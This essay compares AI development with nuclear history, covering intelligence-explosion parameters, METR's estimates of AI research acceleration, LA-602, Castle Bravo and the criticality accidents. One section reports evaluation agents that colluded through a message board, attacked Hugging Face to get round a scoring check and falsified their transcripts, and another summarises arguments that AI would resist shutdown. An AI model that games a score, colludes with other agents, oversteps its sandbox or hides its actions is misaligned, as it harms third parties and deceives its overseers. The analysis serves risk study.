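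The answer depends heavily on both figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many AI tests on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If research resources grew fourfold a year, r would be about 1.3 (the ratio of the logarithms), and progress would accelerate once AI took over the research. If they grew eightfold, r would be about 0.86 and progress would slow. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives one company's figure for compute, but some of that compute serves customers, and research needs more than chips.

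In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. That range is wide enough to allow for either an explosion or a fizzle, and it includes both the fastest case in the table (r = 1.2) and the slowest (r = 0.7).

Davidson has since examined a reason why estimates of r may be too high. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Companies have been increasing their training compute while improving their algorithms, so part of what looks like better software comes from having more chips. In a software-only explosion, the supply of chips would be roughly constant, so that part of the gain would disappear.

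He thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. In his example, which uses invented numbers, correcting for the effect lowers a year's efficiency gain from about 3 times to 2.5 times, which reduces r by about a sixth. A reduction of that size would hardly matter if r were 3, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 1.0, which is the threshold.

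Gains from better data can also be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data collections of different years from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what a leading model uses, so the balance may be different at full scale. If the balance is similar, AI's ability to improve AI depends heavily on whether it can keep finding or making better data as easily as it writes code.

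### Bottlenecks

Rendall and colleagues count the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among the best arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks defenders of the hypothesis assume growth rates they haven't justified. He argues that ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. He adds that exponentially more computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

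Ord points out that chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same progress can therefore be called linear or exponential, depending on the measure. This weakens Thorstad's chess example, but it also weakens any argument that infers an intelligence explosion from a steep graph of AI test scores.

Thorstad's point about slow steps is harder to answer, because a researcher needs compute to test a new idea, and AI can supply many more ideas without supplying any chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times as much labour with the same compute gives about 3.5 times as much progress. The gain would be smaller if ideas and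 experiments substituted for each other less easily than the model assumes. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments, but this helps less with discoveries that show up only in very large training runs, so Davidson's point about scale applies here too.

AI could also help to make more chips. Rendall and colleagues cite Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) for the idea that AI might improve its own software, the quality of its chips, and the capacity to produce them at scale. The two feedback loops involving chips would relieve the shortage of compute but run much more slowly than the software loop, because they require building factories and equipment. An explosion in software alone could start sooner but might also stall sooner.

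### How much AI research AI is doing

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread, notes that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

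If most AI progress has come from software, an explosion in software alone is more plausible. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because a company can train its final model with fairly little compute after using a great deal on the experiments needed to learn how. His account therefore partly supports both sides of the argument over bottlenecks.

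AI already does much of the routine work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's production code. But *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's own account from June 2026, states that no AI can yet design and develop its successor unaided. The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress, because a company can write much more code without learning proportionally more.

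METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the results instead. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, on well-specified tasks, the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

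METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors.

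Tadepalli disputes the 80% figure. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but Anthropic would also have had good reason to buy more compute for experiments once AI was producing more ideas to test. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is the main cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, around the time companies began training models to reason at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist argues that this earlier speed-up was mostly OpenAI's and that Anthropic may have had the same one later. That fits METR's view that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is less clear whether this explains the pace a year later, and the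 redacted evidence might have helped settle the matter.

Even if METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, a doubling of the pace isn't an explosion, because a very good tool could double the speed of research once and then speed it up no further. The equation's accelerating case requires each improvement in AI to make the next one come sooner, and a single comparison between two periods can't establish that.

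AI might also speed up safety research, which matters because the danger of a fast loop depends partly on whether safety work keeps up. But Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. This could hinder safety research, since a misaligned AI that hid its goals would be hard to catch with an automatic check.

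Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Scientific American quotes Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl complaining that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Clark sees evidence that Riedl doesn't, but he also has an interest in promoting his company.

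METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written by people who saw the private data, is more cautious. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Measuring k, and failing to measure r

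Fermi's team could estimate the threshold safely, well before the reaction could sustain itself. While k is below 1, a pile multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), so the neutron count climbs as the pile gets bigger. The physicists measured the count as they added layers, plotted its inverse and extended the line to zero, which told them roughly how large the pile had to be to reach k = 1.

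AI researchers have no such method. They infer r from data on efficiency and spending, much of it secret, that covers only a few years when people did most of the research. Ord shows that returns over a limited period can't establish whether growth will explode, because that depends on later returns. A neutron in the eightieth round of fission behaves like one in the first, but returns to AI research may well change, since a better AI might discover a new kind of algorithm that makes further progress easy, or use up the remaining good ideas.

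Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the level of AI capability is getting harder to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would agree on limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but cautioned that the measure misses reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. A model could therefore become much better at AI research while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

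Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research is done by AI. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times for each stage of training. These times wouldn't show whether r was above 1, but a sharp fall in them would be a warning that people were losing the time they need to check one model before it helps build the next.

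## Knowing beforehand what a first test will do

A technology can be volatile without a feedback loop if it does something its makers failed to predict. The danger is greatest the first time they try it. In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, cited the first atomic test in a comment on a petition about the pace of AI development. Zhao wrote that the Manhattan Project thought the test might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead anyway, and that competition with China could lead AI developers to take similar risks. According to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, however, the physicists had ruled out ignition before the test. They were right about that, but American bomb-makers were wrong or careless about other things, and at least three people died as a result.

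### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer to work on the theory of the bomb. One idea was to use the heat of a fission explosion to fuse deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion joins light nuclei and releases energy, but nuclei repel each other, so it takes enormous heat to make them collide fast enough to fuse. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat could fuse the nitrogen in the air. If it could, each fusion might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere.

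*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, includes a transcript of what Hans Bethe, one of the eight, remembered in 1991. Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe calculated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller was soon convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned. Later, at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, Teller had Emil Konopinski study the problem much more thoroughly.

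The fullest version of the argument is in LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. That was a year after the first test, known as Trinity, so the report may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. It compares the energy that very hot air would gain from nitrogen fusion with the energy it would lose. At such temperatures electrons separate from their nuclei and give off radiation whenever they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating more nitrogen. The report calls the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. As long as this ratio stays above 1, the reaction dies out, as a chain reaction does when k is below 1.

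Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that hit each other hard enough would fuse, and that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts. That was the most they thought likely, and slightly less than a tenth of the energy released by one fission. They also assumed that each nucleus presented a target of 2 barns to another (a barn is a trillionth of a trillionth of a square centimetre), though later measurements suggest that the true figure probably never exceeds 1.

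Even with these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures and was lowest at a little over 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than the middle of a fission explosion. That margin is small, but no bomb could have got the air that hot. The particles that carry the energy of nitrogen fusion travel about 57 metres through air, so a ball of hot air smaller than that would lose too much energy through its surface. Heating a ball that size to that temperature would take all the energy from more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, and the report assumed that at most 1% of a bomb's energy could go into heating the air. The Trinity bomb split about a kilogram of plutonium, so it was about 100 million times too weak.

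Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still allowed for a remote chance that air could burn in some more complicated way, and wrote that the complexity of their argument and the lack of experiments made further work highly desirable. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. An ocean with twenty times as much deuterium as it actually has could, but only if a 20-million-megaton bomb set it off.

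LA-602 is convincing because most of its possible errors would overstate the danger. If nitrogen fused less readily than the physicists assumed, the safety factor would be higher. The argument could fail only if they had left out something important.

### Three in a million

The best-known number in this story probably didn't come from any of these calculations. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine, *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the resulting article, according to which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth were more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", Buck wrote, so the work continued. (Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

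*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. An argument like LA-602's gives a ratio of energy losses to gains. To turn that into a probability, someone would have had to estimate the odds that the physics was wrong, and nobody is known to have done so. According to Bethe, Compton never saw Bethe's calculation or Konopinski's better one, and kept worrying.

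When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe had been slightly less certain soon after the war, when he told a Senate committee, Time reported, that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was defending the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger. Still, the physicists seem to have had good grounds for confidence in July 1945 and better ones later. Before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire. The length of the flash startled James Conant, one of the project's leaders, and he briefly thought the air had caught fire.

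### When the bomb-makers were wrong

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was 15 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT). The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the planned yield as 6 megatons, and other accounts give figures between 4 and 8.

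Its fuel contained lithium, about 40% of it lithium-6 and the rest the heavier lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks up and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute nothing. But a fast enough neutron can break up lithium-7 too, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6, and that American weapons designers later made it their standard main ingredient.

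The safety plan relied on the predicted yield, so it failed when the prediction proved wrong. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) reports that ships supposedly outside the danger zone were not safe and that scientists were stuck in their bunkers. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

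For Ord, Castle Bravo is a reason to doubt that the Manhattan Project managed the ignition risk properly, even though its answer was correct. The Los Alamos scientists had worked on the Bravo calculation for much longer and knew more about fusion by then, yet they still made a major error. With the fate of the world at stake, he thinks, the chance of such an error should have been below 1%. He had made the general argument with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). An estimate of a very small risk has to include the chance that the estimate itself is mistaken:

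P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts a risk at three in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about thirteen in a million. Most of that comes from the possible flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. A threshold like Compton's is therefore almost meaningless unless someone has also asked how often such calculations are wrong.

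Castle Bravo is a slightly unfair comparison, though. Its designers wanted to know the most likely yield, whereas LA-602 set an upper limit. If they had followed LA-602's policy of exaggerating every uncertain danger, they would have counted lithium-7 as fuel when deciding where to put the ships.

The criticality accidents at Los Alamos happened even though the experimenters understood the physics. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it would come to the threshold. The bricks raised k by reflecting escaping neutrons back into the plutonium. Daghlian dropped a brick onto the core, and the reaction began to grow. He took the pile apart by hand and died within 25 days, as APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) recounts.

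Nine months later Louis Slotin was lowering one beryllium-coated half-sphere towards another, with the same core inside, when the screwdriver he was using to keep them apart slipped. Slotin knocked the halves apart and probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he had received nearly 1,000 rads of radiation, well above a lethal dose, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. He died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped assembling critical masses by hand and moved the work to remotely controlled machines. Equipment that separated the parts automatically after a slip could have saved either man, but no new calculation would have.

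### What anyone can calculate about an AI model

Before a company trains a large language model, it can predict the model's pretraining loss rather well. The loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text, falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly along the curve

L = a × C^(−b) + c

Here L is the loss, C is compute, and c is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. Researchers find the constants by training small models and fitting the curve to the results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

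The loss is predictable partly because it averages a very large number of small predictions, so individual surprises mostly cancel out. Averaging also means that the loss gives little warning of specific abilities, since a dangerous skill might affect so few predictions that the average barely changes when a model acquires it.

Many useful or dangerous tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. People who tested only the whole task would see the ability appear suddenly, but they could have predicted it by testing single steps. Forecasters can therefore sometimes predict abilities, and OpenAI did predict GPT-4's results on some programming problems. But forecasters have to think of the ability beforehand, and they need smaller models that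 already have a little of it.

Goals are harder to predict because training rewards what a model produces, and different goals can lead to the same output. A model whose goal is to solve programming problems and one whose goal is to pass the automatic tests will write the same code as long as solving the problem is the only way to pass. They behave differently once there is a way to cheat. The company cannot determine from the loss or the score which model it has trained. Researchers can set up situations in which cheating is possible, but they have to guess which situations will matter later.

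Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, still wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of superintelligence, according to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025). But AI researchers have no equivalent of LA-602's energy balance, which held for air at any temperature and so covered many bombs that nobody had designed yet. Without one, a company's percentage would be a judgement, much like the survey answers about extinction.

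A company can test a finished model before releasing it, but Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target. Even a perfect test of one model would settle less than the Trinity test, which showed that a bomb of that size would not ignite the atmosphere. The air stayed the same after July 1945, so the result also applied to every later bomb of similar size. A later AI model has different weights and may have abilities that the tested one lacked, so the earlier result may not apply to it. Users also give a released model tools and tasks that its testers never tried.

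New bombs could be new experiments too. Trinity contained no lithium, so nobody could learn from its success what lithium-7 would do. But once the designers had found the reaction they had missed, they could measure it and include it in their calculations for every future bomb. When an AI company finds out why one model misbehaved, it may get a better training method, but it doesn't get a constant for predicting how the next model will behave.

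### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI evaluated how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an AI agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work in isolation. Some had impossible tasks because the benchmark included flaws that nobody could exploit.

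On 8 July one of the agents with an impossible task set up a message board that other agents could find. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work of finding a way to cheat, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July they began to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, and about 700 took part. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised this was outside their assigned tasks.

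METR found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring worked, although early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described the motive as stealing the benchmark's solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had discovered how to produce the flags without hacking the target software. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Hundreds of agents apparently attacked another company to get round this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

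METR's numbers deserve more confidence than its account of the motive. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale, by disguising the commands they ran. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

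The incident looks like a case of volatility because of what the agents did together. A single agent cheating on an impossible task would have been unsurprising, but the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't have revealed this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had described escapes similar to OpenAI's and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

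In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames negligence instead. He argues that millions of software developers use AI agents with few problems, but OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and ran many agents in a poorly isolated environment. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway, hoping one will finish a navigation contest before it crashes. A reader objects that companies have to test agents in long, unsupervised runs because criminals and rival states will run them that way whether or not anyone has checked what happens. This is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't excuse weak isolation.

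Newport also thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, but his charge of negligence doesn't depend on that. METR mentions incidents during earlier training and precursor activity from late June, so there had been some warning signs. OpenAI probably couldn't have predicted that its agents would organise themselves as they did, but it didn't need to, because isolation is meant to contain agents whatever they try. Slotin relied on a screwdriver to hold back a reaction he understood. OpenAI had more reason to use reliable barriers, because it didn't understand the behaviour it was holding back, but its barriers were faulty.

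### Deciding how much risk to accept

If Buck's account is accurate, Compton chose a limit before he knew the answer, which at least made it harder to adjust the limit to suit the result. But he and a few colleagues were choosing in secret for everyone on Earth. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a result that allowed the project to continue. He suggests that a second group could have worked on the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the best arguments against going ahead. The project could have done both without telling anyone outside it.

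AI companies usually base their limits on abilities rather than probabilities. A company might decide in advance to add safeguards or delay a release if a model can give serious help with a biological weapon. This avoids having to invent a number like Compton's, and outsiders can check an ability more easily than a percentage. But the company usually chooses the threshold itself and judges whether a model has crossed it. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's July models had passed the early-warning threshold for automated research show how much this depends on judgement.

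A limit that applies only at release can also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In the Los Alamos accidents, both men were likewise measuring how close a core was to the threshold when the core crossed it. Developers therefore need to decide what risks they will accept from testing, as well as from the finished product.

People who agree that such decisions should be conservative may still mean opposite things. Ord traces the confusion to 1939, when Szilard wanted physicists to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility because it was unproven, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord noticed the same misunderstanding at a 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers thought it conservative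 to assume slow progress and safety experts thought the same of fast progress. LA-602 was conservative in Szilard's sense. For an evaluation of hacking agents, that would mean assuming they will escape and asking beforehand what they could reach.

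## What an AI system is that a bomb is not

Most critics of the nuclear comparison accept that AI could do great harm, but they argue that policies copied from nuclear history will fail because AI is a different kind of thing from a bomb. Some of the differences they list undermine parts of the comparison, while others suggest that AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons.

### General use and profit

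In a 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argue against treating AI as a non-proliferation problem. They point out that nuclear power, the main peaceful use of fission, supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in nearly every industry. Even armed forces will mostly use it for jobs such as supporting decisions. They concede that AI might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction, but argue that having more people with physics doctorates would too, and nobody regulates degrees like weapons.

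The remark about degrees is weaker than it looks, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, whereas a model can help millions of people on the day of its release. Governments have also sometimes restricted teaching. In 2006 the UN Security Council called on states not to train Iranians in subjects that would advance Iran's sensitive nuclear work.

AI's wide usefulness is a more serious problem for the control claim. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so inspectors know which activities to look for. AI has no such dividing line between peaceful and harmful uses, because a system that helps chemists find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

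The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is a little blurred. France extracts plutonium from spent fuel to make more fuel, and centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb. But inspectors can at least measure how enriched a sample is, whereas nobody has a similar way to measure how close an AI model is to being dangerous.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can answer the objection that AI isn't a weapon, since they compare it with chemical and biological technologies as well as nuclear ones. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and the German army used it as a poison gas in 1915. Governments eventually banned chemical weapons while keeping the chemical industry, and international inspectors now visit commercial plants. So a technology can be useful almost everywhere and still need controls against mass killing. The comparison is a weaker answer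 to Klyman and Piliero, because chemical inspectors have lists of the substances that matter most, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

Profit makes the race worse. A government building its first bomb spends money for years before it has anything it can use. An AI company can sell each model and use the income to build the next. Klyman and Piliero also list advantages that don't plateau among the features that only AI has. Once a state can destroy its enemy's cities, more warheads add little, although the United States and the Soviet Union still had more than 60,000 between them in the mid-1980s. A company that already has a better model can nearly always gain by improving it further.

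The need to please customers can restrain a company, since people avoid products that delete their files or leak their secrets, but it mainly encourages the company to fix faults that customers notice. If a model helps someone make a virus, other customers may notice nothing until the virus causes an epidemic.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI shifts the balance of power gradually, while the bomb shifts it sharply once a country has one. They mention the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites as a sign of how much that threshold matters, since Israel and the United States bombed a country that had no nuclear weapon, because they feared it might get one. The threshold is real but not quite as sharp as they suggest. North Korea's first test, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton, and the country became a much greater threat to the United States once it had missiles that could cross the Pacific.

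Horowitz and Kahn also concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, which would make the value of AI binary after all. They set this possibility aside because the concept of superintelligence is ambiguous and unproven. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about exactly this case, so the two sides disagree less about present AI than about whether to plan for superintelligence. For any model that exists today, Horowitz and Kahn have the stronger argument.

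### Copying and public release

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second could send it anywhere in a little over two hours. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with helping another country build a bomb, which means moving reactors, centrifuges, fuel and scientists across borders while intelligence agencies watch. Running the model, however, takes a machine with several high-end chips, which is one reason many proposals to control AI focus on hardware.

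Companies also give models away. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them, and the developer loses control, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that Klyman and Piliero describe as easy and cheap. In 2024 they wrote that many models one generation behind the best were free to download. In late 2026 the gap is still small, and the best open models, which are Chinese, are some months behind.

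This difference is central to *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche, who work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write, in a sentence Gibbons quotes, that nuclear weapons have no analogue to "the public release of a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability".

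The nearest thing to a counterexample is the Smyth Report of August 1945, in which the US government told the public in general terms how it had made the bomb. Readers learned a good deal of physics but still lacked the plutonium to build one. Someone who downloads an AI model gets the working product and can add their own tools and training. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the long experience of checking nuclear agreements as one area where the analogy does give useful guidance.

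Copying weakens the control claim more than it weakens any other claim. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. In the 1990s, for instance, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Supporters of one program, PGP, exported its code as a printed book, which the rules allowed, and people abroad scanned it into their computers. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risk from open models if governments apply them at the right points. Governments have to act before a model is published, because they cannot recall the copies afterward.

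Klyman and Piliero go too far when they suggest that companies that keep their weights private can offer few assurances either. Such a company can monitor how people use its model, block users and withdraw the model, as long as nobody steals the weights. The important distinction is therefore whether a model's developer still controls it.

Copying matters for lethality because it increases the number of people who could attempt an attack. Nine states have nuclear weapons. If an open model could reliably guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the number of possible attackers would depend on how many people had the skill and the wish to use it. Releasing a model openly also has benefits that have no nuclear parallel. Outside researchers can study the model for faults, defenders can use it to repair software, and no single company or government controls access to it. For present models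 these benefits may well outweigh the harm, but a release cannot be undone, and people may find new ways to misuse a model long after its developer has tested it.

Easy copying also makes a lasting monopoly less likely. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, even with Soviet spies at Los Alamos. A rival that stole a model's weights could end a lead in AI in an afternoon, unless the leader's advantage came from having far more chips to run the model on. A lead that rivals can copy is worth less, which ought to make racing less attractive, but the leader could equally decide to use the lead before it disappears.

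### Goals of its own

A warhead has no goals, so engineers can add switches and locks that it will never try to get past. This is partly why no nuclear explosion has resulted when aircraft have crashed with nuclear weapons aboard or dropped them by mistake. One such lock, the electronic permissive action link, keeps a warhead from going off until someone enters a code. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union. They quote the former White House official Jason Matheny, who wants to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its rivals use.

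That would be hard to design because AI agents may look for ways around it, as OpenAI's agents did with their scoring when they broke into Hugging Face.

Nuclear forces have long experience of guarding against staff who may act on goals of their own. In a paper included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Panda describes the US Personnel Reliability Program, which vets the people who work with nuclear weapons, and recommends similar care over those who operate powerful AI in armed forces. American rules also forbid anybody to be alone with a warhead, since two people are less likely to go wrong at the same moment than one person is to go wrong alone. This precaution may not work for AI agents, because two copies of a model have identical weights, so whatever leads one astray may also lead the other astray.

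Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see a much greater danger in agency. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue in their book that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, partly because training rewards behaviour without fixing the goals behind it. They add that almost any goal would give a very capable AI a reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.

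If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the lethality and volatility claims are too mild. Every government with nuclear weapons has been able to decide against using them, and has done so since August 1945, but nobody could make that decision for a misaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's view also contradicts the usual balance-of-power claim that the first country to build the technology gains the most. The country that built the atomic bomb controlled it and benefited from it, but the makers of a misaligned superintelligence would lose control along with everyone else.

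A Lawfare review of the book notes that some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit incentives to succeed. Those incentives favour agency, because customers will pay more for a program that can work alone for a day than for one that needs constant instructions. If AI becomes uncontrollable only at some unknown level of ability, every profitable model below that level will make the next one look safe. The bomb's builders did not face this temptation, because they knew from the start that it was for killing people.

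All this depends heavily on the words "by default". The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents will pursue a score by means nobody authorised. It didn't show that they have lasting goals or want power for its own sake, and we don't yet know whether training tends to produce such goals in more capable systems. Some agency may even help with safety, since a company can train a model to refuse to help with a biological weapon, which no engineer could do with a warhead. So far such refusals are unreliable, as most of the novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found.

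### Private companies and single executives

Governments or their contractors have built every nuclear weapon. In 2023, according to Klyman and Piliero, companies made 51 notable AI models and governments made two. In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss nuclear lessons for AI. Several objected to Washington's habit of invoking the Manhattan Project. They argued that the US government isn't the main builder of AI, so it can't rely on secrecy and direct control to manage the danger.

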